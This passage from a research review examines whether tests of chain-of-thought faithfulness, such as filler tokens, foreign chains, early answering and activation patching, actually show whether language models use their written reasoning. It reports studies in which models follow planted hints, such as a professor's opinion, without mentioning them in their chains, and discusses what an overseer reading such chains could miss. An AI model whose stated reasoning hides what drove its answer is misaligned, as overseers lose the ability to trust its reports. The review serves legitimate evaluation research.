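The results for Llama 2 and Falcon suggest that the foreign chain may have done harm because the models copied the option letter at its end. A model that always did so would be right about a quarter of the time and would change about three quarters of its answers. Both models' results are very close to these figures, but random guessing would produce the same figures. Counting how often the new answer matches the letter in the foreign chain would distinguish copying from guessing.

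### Following the other problem

The main experiment in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tests whether Qwen3-4B benefits from seeing four earlier attempts at a competition problem before it writes its own solution. To check whether unrelated text could also lower accuracy, Farmanfarmaian replaced the attempts with solutions of similar length to other problems, leaving out any that happened to end in the right answer to the original problem.

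Accuracy was 16.4 points lower than when the model saw only the problem, with a 95% interval from 9.1 to 24.1 points. The model gave 192 wrong replies out of 220. In 104 of these, nearly half of all replies, it gave an answer from one of the unrelated solutions, though it could have ignored them and started afresh. Coincidence can explain few of these matches, because the answers to such problems vary widely.

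This is an extreme case. The prompt presented the solutions as candidates for the problem at hand, which comes close to telling the model to choose one. They were also very long, and the length alone may have hurt performance. An irrelevant chain in the model's own reply isn't presented as a candidate, but it does look like the model's own work.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prefilled a reasoning model's thinking block with reasoning about another question and left the block open, so the model could notice the mistake and start again. Their main models were five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the questions came from mathematics, science and coding.

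When asked directly, the large models recognized almost every irrelevant text as irrelevant, but they were much worse at recovering when the same text was inserted into their own thinking. Irrelevant reasoning was among the most harmful kinds of text that Yang and colleagues inserted. The largest loss from any kind was 92% of a model's original accuracy. Rambling with no content, such as "Let me break this down step by step", did less harm. This suggests that the other problem's content caused the harm, although the rambling was also much shorter.

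Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain into the 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning, then read 30 of the resulting failures. In 28, the model continued in the manner of the irrelevant text. It reconsidered in 29 of the 30, but only to check a step within the reasoning it was already following. In 30 successes, it identified the mismatch while thinking 16 times, returned to the real question in its final response nine times, and reached the right answer by luck five times. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the irrelevant text helped only a little.

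Larger models were no better at this. With these short insertions, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Differences in Substantivity across model sizes could therefore reflect how easily each model is misled rather than how much it uses its own chain of thought.

When a model generates freely after irrelevant reasoning, its score mostly measures whether it returns to the original question. Answer-only mode stops the model from continuing with the wrong problem, but the model can still copy a number from the irrelevant reasoning. This is a real risk in the tasks used by Liu and colleagues, because a count of business days and the area of an island are both plausible answers to a question about the number of swaps.

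### Being misled without having needed the chain

An incorrect chain of thought can change a model's answers even on a task where the model doesn't need a chain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested two replacements for the chain across 20 combinations of model and dataset. An ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the combinations. An incorrect chain changed answers more often, and it changed more than half of them in every model on a task about spotting anachronisms, where the original chain added least to accuracy. The incorrect chains addressed the right question, so they probably misled the models more than reasoning about another problem would. But an experimenter who had tested only incorrect chains would have concluded that the models relied heavily on chains they could do without.

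Much of the risk of misleading the model comes from the answer stated at the end of the chain. In a test of 150 commonsense questions, Garcia found that ending the chain with a wrong answer lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 82% to 10%, and that the model gave that wrong answer 76% of the time. Cutting off a chain from another problem before its final answer should therefore make it less misleading, although a model might still use an intermediate result.

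Text without calculations or a conclusion, such as the Wikipedia passages that Wang and Wei used, seems to do little harm. But it lacks the format of reasoning, so it controls for less than a chain of thought from another problem does.

These results make a low Substantivity score more informative than a high one. If a correct answer remains as probable as before despite the foreign chain's misleading numbers, the model can hardly have been relying on the particular content of its own chain. A collapse in probability could mean either that the model needed its own reasoning or that it followed the foreign chain. Removing the chain in a separate run and counting answers taken from the foreign chain would help to distinguish these explanations.

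## Tasks where meaningless text does as well as the reasoning

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a task on which meaningless text did almost as well as real reasoning. In this task, one model tries to talk another out of a correct answer, and the score is how often it succeeds. Padding and random tokens contain no rival answer that could mislead a model, but on AIME random tokens also gave the models no useful information, and accuracy fell to 12.5% or less.

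### Talking a model out of a right answer

Zhao and colleagues used four-option exam questions from MMLU and arranged the options so that A was always correct. They kept only the questions that Qwen2.5-7B, the model to be persuaded, initially answered correctly. The persuader, Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, had to assume that option D was right and argue for it. An example question from a related test asks for another name for a stack, a way of storing data. The right answer is LIFO memory, but the persuader defends LILO memory in a message that begins "D. The answer makes perfect sense!"

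Qwen then received the question, the options and the persuader's message, which the prompt attributed to another participant, and had to reply with a single letter. The persuasion rate is the percentage of questions on which Qwen switched to D.

The persuader reasoned before writing its message. The experimenters either sent this reasoning with the message, left it out, or replaced it with something else. The argument for D stayed the same throughout.

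| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8 |
| Padding tokens | 62.3 |
| Random tokens | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |
| Another model's thinking | 32.4 |

Zhao and colleagues made the padding, the random tokens and the repeated conclusion as long as the original thinking, but did not match the length of the other model's thinking. Sending the persuader's thinking raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points. Padding raised it by 16.0 points, so with padding as the baseline, the content of the thinking adds only 3.5 points. Repeating the conclusion raised the rate more than the thinking did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models tend to find longer messages more convincing, even when the added text has no content.

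### Length and a stated conclusion

They also tested each kind of text at fixed lengths. The table gives persuasion rates in percent.

| Tokens added | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Random tokens | 54.7 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The persuader was slightly more persuasive with 1,000 tokens of padding than with its own thinking, which averaged 362 tokens. The kind of meaningless text also matters, since 20 padding tokens had almost no effect, while 20 random tokens raised the persuasion rate by more than eight points.

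Padding tokens may not be neutral. Programs use them to fill out short inputs, and models normally ignore them. But in Qwen2.5, the padding token also marks the end of a document. If the experiment used that token, a long run of them may have made the question look like part of an earlier document. This can't explain the effect of the random text, because Zhao and colleagues excluded special tokens from it.

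In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept the text at 362 tokens and varied how many copies of the conclusion it contained, filling the rest with padding. One copy gave a persuasion rate of about 73% whether it came at the beginning, middle or end, and ten copies gave between 72.6% and 74.1%. A single statement therefore worked about as well as ten, although they describe the effect as one of repetition.

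The effects of length and of the conclusion partly add up. Twenty tokens of conclusion raised the rate from 46.3% with the argument alone to 62.3%. Padding as long as the original thinking, with no conclusion in it, raised the rate by the same amount. The two together raised it to about 73%.

Larger models might react less, as they did to wrong final answers in Garcia's tests. Zhao and colleagues also found weaker models easier to persuade.

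### Giving in is easier than finding an answer

Every question in the persuasion experiment has a right answer, but the score rises when Qwen abandons it. The message in every condition already contains an argument for D, so the added text can raise the score without supplying any information, just by making Qwen less likely to keep its original answer. On an AIME problem, a model has to find one number out of a thousand, and padding contains no information about which one is correct. The high scores for padding in the persuasion experiment are therefore no reason to expect high scores on problems like these.

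It is also unclear why length helps. Qwen may treat a long message as a strong one, as Zhao and colleagues believe, or the extra tokens may weaken the influence of the question, which comes before them in the prompt. If the second explanation is right, Qwen should also choose options B and C more often, even though nobody has argued for them. Another test would be to put the padding before the question. If it worked just as well there, distance from the question could not be the reason.

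Similar scores also don't show that the content of the thinking had no effect on Qwen, since the thinking may have changed its answers to some questions and the padding its answers to others. Content did matter when the experimenters substituted thinking about the same question from another persuader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The persuasion rate fell to 32.4%, well below the rate with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning, but Gemini's reasoning may instead have been sound. A capable model told to defend a false answer may first work out the true one, and the thinking given to Qwen would then have included it.

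The experiment does not show whether the persuader needed its thinking, because every condition kept the argument it had written afterward. Qwen also had to answer immediately. Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of models on MMLU and found that when the persuaded model could see the persuader's thinking, letting the persuaded model think first lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 10.4 points.

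### Images and driving decisions

Filler does much worse when a model needs information from the text. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studied image generators that write out reasoning before they draw. The prompts, such as "a bird embodying French heritage", describe something without naming it, and another model scores each picture from 0 to 2.

Their main generator, BAGEL, averaged 0.87 with no reasoning and 1.27 with its own. It scored 0.82 with general photography advice padded to the same length, and 1.24 with a description of about 30 words from an unrelated language model. BAGEL therefore needed a description of what to draw, but not most of the prose around it.

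Even here, the advantage of reasoning over filler nearly disappeared on prompts where BAGEL already drew the right thing without reasoning. On those prompts, it scored 1.88 with no reasoning, 1.82 with its own reasoning and 1.73 with filler. Reasoning had almost nothing left to improve. A tie between reasoning and filler across a whole benchmark could therefore occur simply because most of its items are easy.

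Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found that padding did nearly as well as the reasoning on one driving task but much worse on another. Their model looks at the road, writes its reasoning, and then either names a direction or lists the points of a path. They replaced the reasoning with padding of equal length, which keeps the later tokens in their usual positions, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct decision fell. It fell by only 0.09 for paths, but by an average of 1.81 for directions, which makes the correct decision about six times less probable.

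Despite the large drop for directions, the task may not require reasoning. A version trained to name directions without reasoning scored 73.5 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, slightly more than the 72.1 of the version that reasoned. Lin and colleagues also trained a version on a mixture in which half the examples gave the decision before the reasoning. This version scored 71.7 when it reasoned first, but replacing its reasoning with padding lowered the log-probability by only 0.31. The original model seems to have depended on its reasoning largely because all its training examples gave the reasoning before the decision.

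### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak*, the conversation study mentioned earlier, uses neutral filler to separate the effect of losing the content from the effect of disrupting the format. At each point in a group conversation, the model decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The assistant should speak at about 13% of these points.

Without reasoning, the main model, Qwen3-8B, almost always speaks, including at 98.9% of the points where it should stay silent. With reasoning, it speaks at 23.2% of those points, but misses 57.9% of the points where it should speak.

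Cutting the chain of thought in half changed 27.7% of the model's decisions, while using neutral text of the same length instead changed 40.3%. The first figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the model often relied on the missing half. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, and the model tends to speak when it isn't reasoning. Judging by its error rates, a complete return to that behavior would have changed between two thirds and three quarters of its decisions, so the neutral text produced more than half of that shift.

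The two conditions differ by 12.6 percentage points, too large a difference to attribute to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸). *Why2Speak* attributes this difference to content, because the model stayed closer to its original decisions with half a chain than with neutral text. That interpretation holds only if the neutral text replaced the whole chain, as one passage of the paper indicates. According to another passage, it replaced only the missing half. If so, both conditions contained the same first half, and the 12.6 points measure the harm from adding filler.

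The difference may also come partly from how familiar each kind of text is to the models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that the models can answer from incomplete thinking, an ability that emerged without explicit training. Neutral filler is probably less familiar input, so it could disrupt their decisions more than half a chain does, even if the content of the half chain did not matter.

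Confusing format with content can also undermine training. To make Qwen3-8B's decisions depend more on its reasoning, the experimenters gave it a bonus for correct decisions that changed when they cut the chain short. The difference between neutral text and half a chain fell from 12.6 points before training to between 6.3 and 11.0 points in three training runs. A model can earn this bonus by relying on the presence of a complete chain, without making more use of its content.

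### When a model needs something in the gap

In Qwen3 models, an empty thinking block is an instruction to answer without reasoning. Their developers kept an empty block in the training examples that had direct answers, so that users could turn reasoning off by inserting one. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models, including the 8B version, inherited both the reasoning and non-reasoning modes from the larger ones. An experimenter who empties the block therefore removes the reasoning and also switches the model to its non-reasoning mode. In the conversation task, the model almost always speaks when it is in that mode.

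Removing reasoning can mislead even without such a switch. In the two-question test by Baherwani and colleagues, deleting the first span of reasoning lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 94.4%, but one random token restored it. An experimenter who only deleted the span would have credited its reasoning with 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. In the persuasion experiment, by contrast, 20 padding tokens had almost no effect, while hundreds had a large one.

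One way to reduce this problem is to mark where the reasoning would have been. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the experimenters replaced the chain with an ellipsis and "So the best answer is:", but kept the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples. For a separate no-chain test, they also removed the reasoning from the examples and changed the instructions. They expected the ellipsis version to be easier, because the model could still learn from the examples how to approach the question. The ellipsis avoids a mismatch with the expected format, but the model may score higher with it than with a prompt that contains no reasoning at all.

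## Do the tests tell used reasoning from unused reasoning?

Lanham and colleagues described their larger models' reasoning as less faithful because those models more often gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on other models and found that this measure could mostly reflect how often a model is right. Several later studies have also evaluated faithfulness tests, using explanations known to be false, human labels, or the model's internal activations.

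### A score that follows accuracy

Bentham and colleagues used the same eight multiple-choice tasks to test Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Google's FLAN models with 77 million to 20 billion, and Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without a chain on 99.6% of AQuA questions. Nearly all its chains would be post-hoc by Lanham and colleagues' reasoning, but the model was right only about a quarter of the time.

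In TruthfulQA's original option order, A is always correct, and the small model scored 100% without a chain of thought because it chose A whatever the question was. When the experimenters shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

To correct for such habits, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a chain, shuffling the options in between, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided:

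corrected score = (share of answers that stay the same when the chain is added) / (share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled)

The table applies this to three imaginary models and 100 questions with four options each.

| Model | Same answer with and without chain | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25 | 25 | 1 |
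| Always right | 100 | 25 | 4 |

Without the correction, the model that always chooses A looks the same as the one that is always right. The correction separates them because the model that is always right changes its letter after the shuffle unless the correct option stays in the same place.

In a linear fit across the real models and tasks, accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the uncorrected score (R² = 0.025) and 74% of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues doubt that a model's chains become less faithful merely because it gets more questions right, and caution against using the score to measure faithfulness.

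Part of this relation comes from the arithmetic, because the denominator falls as accuracy rises, as the imaginary models show. But the relation was even stronger (R² = 0.862) in a version without division, in which the experimenters ordered the options differently with and without the chain. Accuracy constrains that version too. If a model is right on 90% of questions both with and without a chain, the two sets of answers must agree on at least 80% of the questions, however the model produced them.

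The uncorrected score measured dependence correctly, since a model that always chooses A doesn't need its chain. But a chain may still be accurate even if the model doesn't need it. Bentham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may have learned during training the information that its reasoning steps contain, and may use it whether or not it writes the steps down.

Some of the original pattern reappeared. Larger Llama 2 models kept the same answer more often, both before and after the correction. Among the Pythia models, dependence was highest at about one billion parameters instead of 13 billion, and the correction flattened much of the curve. The FLAN results deserve less weight because the published ARC Easy figures are identical for three models of very different sizes.

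### Explanations known to be true or false of a model

A test is easier to judge when the experimenter knows in advance which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this by changing the facts a model works from. For example, if the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher and asks whether she is a singer, the model should answer no. "She is a researcher, not a singer" is a faithful explanation, while "She is a lawyer, not a singer" supports the same answer but is unfaithful.

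A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Choosing by coin toss gives 0.5. A tie counts as a failure.

The experiment covered four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies between countries and cities, counting the objects in a category, and answering questions that require several facts. The filler test replaced the explanation with dots, and its score was the absolute change in the probability of the model's answer. Early answering cut off a third of the explanation and used the same score. Paraphrasing reworded the explanation, and here a smaller change counted as more faithful. The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

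| Task | Filler, Qwen | Filler, Gemma | Early answering, Qwen | Early answering, Gemma | Paraphrasing, Qwen | Paraphrasing, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Analogies | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Counting | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Several facts | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

None of the tests that Zaman and Srivastava tried beat chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, with five of its eight scores significantly above 0.5. On questions requiring several facts, no test scored significantly above chance.

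The filler test's best score was 0.82, but it scored much lower in three other setups. It scored 0.30 with the assistant version of the same Qwen model. With the original version, it scored 0.46 when the experimenters changed the fact in the model's weights instead of its prompt, and 0.48 when the model wrote the explanations itself. Larger models did not consistently raise the score. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter assistants, it rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on facts but fell from 0.33 to 0.08 on counting.

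Scores far below 0.5 suggest that the filler test often ranks the unfaithful explanation above the faithful one, unless many pairs tie. The scoring method could cause this. The test replaces both explanations with dots, so the answer's probability after the replacement is about the same for each, and the score depends mainly on how far each explanation had moved the probability from that value. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 after dots, 0.95 after the faithful explanation, and 0.75 after the unfaithful one, which contradicts the prompt. The change is 0.05 for the faithful explanation and 0.15 for the unfaithful one, so the unfaithful one gets the higher score. The answer does depend more on the unfaithful explanation in this example, so dependence is a poor guide to faithfulness here.

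Zaman and Srivastava also compared these continuous scores with the original yes-or-no scores, which record only whether the answer changed. For the filler test with Qwen, diagnosticity on facts was 0.82 with continuous scores and 0.008 with yes-or-no scores. On questions requiring several facts, it was 0.52 and 0.05. Continuous scores did better on every task for all four ways of altering the chain. However, a yes-or-no score has only two values, so most pairs probably tie, and every tie counts as a failure. A diagnosticity of 0.008 therefore means that the test almost never distinguished the explanations, not that the unfaithful one scored higher 99% of the time.

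The kind of filler also matters. The 2023 experiments put dots in place of each character, which produced a long, repetitive string. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replaced the whole chain with a single ellipsis. They cite their earlier work as evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements, but give no figures for the difference there. A single ellipsis avoids the unfamiliar runs of dots that may have lowered accuracy in the 2023 experiments, but it doesn't preserve the chain's length.

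These results depend on whether changing the fact worked. To check, Zaman and Srivastava measured how surprising each explanation was to the model, expecting the faithful one to be less surprising. It was nearly always less surprising in the fact-checking task, but in fewer than half the pairs in the analogy task, perhaps because the new facts conflicted with well-known capitals. The analogy scores are therefore weak evidence about the tests.

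### Agreement with human readers

Edited facts produce short, artificial explanations. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses more than 1,000 chains that four models wrote for questions in logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labeled each chain faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they could not settle. They labeled about a third of the chains unfaithful.

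The experimenters then ran several automatic tests on the same chains. For early answering, removing steps and adding mistakes, they counted an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. They also had another language model read and judge each chain. They did not run a filler-token test.

The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

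| Test and task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, LogiQA | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Early answering, AQuA | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Removing steps, LogiQA | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Removing steps, AQuA | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Adding mistakes, LogiQA | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Adding mistakes, AQuA | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
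| Model as judge, LogiQA | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Model as judge, AQuA | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Early answering agreed with the experts barely more than chance on LogiQA, and not much more than chance on AQuA, except with Llama. Many of the small differences are probably noise, since randomly assigned labels scored from −0.21 to 0.07 across the models and tasks. Adding mistakes did better on algebra, where later steps usually build on earlier ones.

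The simple agreement rate would have hidden some of these failures. For GPT-4o-mini on AQuA, early answering matched the experts' labels on 89% of the chains, but its kappa was slightly negative. This can happen only when one label is much more common than the other, so a test can match most labels without detecting anything.

The human labels may be unreliable, because the experts could see only the text. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals, and arguments that focus on the chosen option, so they would accept a smooth, complete chain even if the model never used it.

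The experts could also wrongly label a chain unfaithful. On a question about what "coma" originally stood for, the model noted that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concluded that it was not an abbreviation, and chose the correct option. The experts labeled this chain unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow from the etymology.

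The judge model has an advantage in this comparison because it reads the same text as the experts and looks for similar faults. Its higher kappa shows that it can imitate their reading. Early answering's low figures show that the test can't replace the experts' reading, but it may still measure dependence correctly. Shen and colleagues describe the visible signs as substitutes for an internal process that nobody can observe, and plan to compare them with evidence from inside the models.

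### Replacing the states at the chain's positions

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for evidence of that kind. They ran a model on the same prompt with and without a chain of thought. At one layer of the run with the chain, they replaced the internal values at the chain's positions with values from the run without it, and measured how far the log-probability of a given answer fell. Because any replacement might disturb the model, they repeated the test at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the chain and averaged the result over several draws.

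Their CoT Mediation Index, or CMI, combines the two drops. If D_chain is the drop from replacing the chain's positions and D_random is the average drop from replacing the others, then

CMI = (D_chain − D_random) / (D_chain + D_random)

The index is zero when D_random is the larger drop or when both drops are tiny, and its denominator has a minimum size so that very small drops don't inflate it. Like Substantivity, the index can be high when the probability has barely moved. Drops of 0.06 and 0.02 give (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.5, the same as drops of 0.6 and 0.2.

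The main results come from 20 yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA. The table shows seven of the 11 models, with the index averaged over questions and layers.

| Model | Average CMI | Layers above zero on an average question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.2 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.9 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.8 |
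| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.0 |

In most models, only a few layers had an index above zero. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which Microsoft trained specifically to reason, scored much higher than phi-4, a model almost four times its size. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often bypass their written reasoning and that size alone doesn't make them use it.

The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion because the models did not write the chains. On StrategyQA, the experiment used facts, smaller questions and evidence supplied with the dataset in place of a chain. On TruthfulQA, it used only the sentence "Let's think step by step." The paper describes the index, which was close to zero for almost every TruthfulQA answer, as near-total bypass, although that sentence contains no reasoning for the models to bypass.

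The GSM8K test did include worked solutions. With DialoGPT-large, a model built for conversation, the index ranged from zero on five of 20 problems to 0.87 on another. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues treat the zeros as cases of post-hoc rationalization. But when given only the question, the model assigned the correct answer a probability below 1% on every problem, so it had not already worked out those answers internally.

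A low index can also occur when the model used its chain, as the paper acknowledges. Attention in the early layers can copy information from the chain to later positions. Replacing the chain's values in a later layer then has no effect, so an average over all layers will be low if the copying happens early.

When the random draw includes positions from the question, the control underestimates how much the model reacts to a disturbance. Both prompts begin with the same question, and these models compute each position only from the text up to that point, so the question's positions hold the same values in both runs and replacing them changes nothing. The more of these positions a draw contains, the more of the drop at the chain's positions the index counts as an effect of the chain's content. The two prompts also differ in length, and the paper does not explain what replaces chain positions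 that have no counterpart in the shorter one. Two of the 11 models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical published results, which suggests a copying error.

### Chains that matter but leave something out

These tests may still be useful even if they measure dependence rather than faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava argue in their later study that a chain can help produce an answer even when it omits something important.

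A common test of faithfulness plants a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B and its chain does not mention the hint, the test classifies the chain as unfaithful. One study also used hints that put the answer in hidden-looking metadata or marked the correct options with black squares. At least 80% of the chains that accompanied a switch failed the test in the study's three models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

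Zaman and Srivastava then took the chains that had failed, left the hint in the prompt, and replaced each chain with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, they counted the chain as faithful by the filler test. In many combinations of model, task and hint, more than 20% of the chains passed. With the black-squares hint, the share reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B and 72% with two larger models. With the metadata hint, almost none of the larger models' chains passed, except those of Qwen3-32B on OpenBookQA.

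A language model checked whether each chain mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the chains it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. The results still held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

They also used a test that makes a model unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then checks whether its answer without a chain changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way passed. This test requires the model to give the same answer with and without its chain, whereas a chain passes the filler test only if replacing it changes the answer. Largely different chains therefore pass the two tests, because the filler test detects answers that need the written text, while the unlearning test detects answers that rely on the same knowledge as the text.

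Another experiment separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the chain. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the original chain and c_h the chain written after the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model reads the chain written after the hint but no longer sees the hint. With the professor's hint, this effect differed significantly from zero for all three smaller models on all three tasks, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. So the hint influenced the answer partly through the chain. But a chain written after the hint may name the hinted option, and the model could copy that option, as in Garcia's experiments.

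Zaman and Srivastava describe many of these chains as incomplete rather than unfaithful. As further evidence, they had models write many chains for each question and estimated how often at least one chain in a group would mention the hint. With Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, the estimate approached 90% for groups of 16. It was much lower for the other small models, and larger groups made little difference with the other hints.

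The share of groups in which at least one chain mentions the hint must rise with group size whenever a model has any chance of mentioning it. If each chain had an independent 13% chance, at least one of 16 chains would mention the hint 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%, of the time. The rise shows that the model can report the hint, but not that the chains without a mention were otherwise accurate.

The filler results are similarly limited because they rely on the yes-or-no version of the test. In Zaman and Srivastava's earlier study, that version gave the faithful explanation a higher score in at most 5% of pairs. Passing it is evidence that the model needed some text where the chain would be, or needed the answer stated there, but not that the chain gives the true reasons for the answer.

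That narrower finding can still matter to an overseer. Suppose a model argues for option B from facts about chemistry after reading the professor's opinion, and returns to option A when the argument is removed. The written argument helped produce the answer, so reading it could reveal a bad step, and changing it could change the answer. But the overseer would not learn that the professor's opinion had prompted the argument without removing the opinion from the prompt and running the model again.

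## Choosing a baseline and reading the result

Each control removes something different from the chain, so none is the right baseline for every claim. To attribute an effect to one feature of a chain, an experimenter has to compare two texts that differ in that feature and little else.

### What each comparison isolates

Each row of the table gives the difference between two accuracies. All the scores must come from the same questions and the same answering mode, because a model that generates freely can write a new chain to replace the missing one.

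| Comparison | What the difference measures | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No chain − guessing | What the model can recall or work out from the question alone | The guessing rate is right for this model, and the grader can read the answers it gives without a chain |
| Filler − no chain | The effect of extra token positions, plus any cue in the filler | The filler doesn't distract the model or break its answer format |
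| Irrelevant reasoning − filler | The effect of fluent text in the form of reasoning | The other problem's numbers and conclusion don't mislead the model |
| Intact chain − irrelevant reasoning | The effect of content about this problem, including any stated answer | The same, since a misleading substitute makes this difference too large |
| Intact chain − chain with the answer masked | What the model loses when it can't copy the answer | The mask does no harm itself, and the remaining text doesn't give the answer away |

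The guessing rate for four-option questions is 25% only if the experimenter has shuffled the options. The small Pythia model that Bentham and colleagues tested scored 100% on TruthfulQA by always choosing A.

As an invented example, suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions with no chain, 44% with filler, 38% with irrelevant reasoning, 62% with the answer masked and 70% with its chain intact. From top to bottom, the differences in the table are then 15, 4, −6, 32 and 8 points. The first four add up to the 45 points between guessing (25%) and the intact chain. The 8 points for the stated answer are already included in the 32.

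Reasoning about another problem scored 6 points below filler. It gives the model no less information about this problem than dots do, so it probably misled or distracted the model. If so, the intact chain's 32-point advantage over that reasoning includes recovery from the harm. Its advantage over filler is only 26 points.

The steps always add up, but they are not separate causes. Filler may add four points when the model has nothing else to read and none when it has a chain. To measure what extra positions contribute alongside real reasoning, an experimenter should add filler to a real chain, as Wang and Reid did with their padded solutions.

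### How much of the benefit survives

Experimenters often want to state how much of a chain's benefit survives a change such as shuffling. For this they can rescale the scores so that the floor becomes 0 and the intact chain becomes 1:

rescaled score = (altered − floor) / (intact − floor)

Researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, use the same ratio. In the benchmark *MIB* (2025), a score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means it matches the whole model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the ratio faithfulness, meaning how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, not whether an explanation is true.

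OLMo's results on GPQA show how much the baseline matters. In answer-only mode, OLMo scored 58.1% with its chain of thought intact and 48.0% after Chen and colleagues shuffled the words.

| Floor | Floor accuracy (%) | Calculation | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None subtracted | 0 | 48.0 / 58.1 | 83% |
| No chain | 35.9 | 12.1 / 22.2 | 55% |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 23.0 / 33.1 | 69% |
| Random tokens | 28.3 | 19.7 / 29.8 | 66% |
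| Random words | 22.2 | 25.8 / 35.9 | 72% |

The same 10-point loss can therefore look like a sixth of the benefit or nearly half of it, depending on the floor. The score is 1 − (intact − altered)/(intact − floor), so a lower floor increases the denominator and makes the same loss look smaller. A control that harms the model lowers the floor and so makes every milder change to the chain look almost harmless.

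The 55% figure is the most useful for assessing the claim that shuffled words still help OLMo, because OLMo can score 35.9% without any chain. The 83% figure includes answers that OLMo could have given from the question alone. The choice of baseline matters much less on AIME, where a guess is almost never right. GPT-OSS retained between 63% and 68% after word shuffling, depending on which baseline is subtracted.

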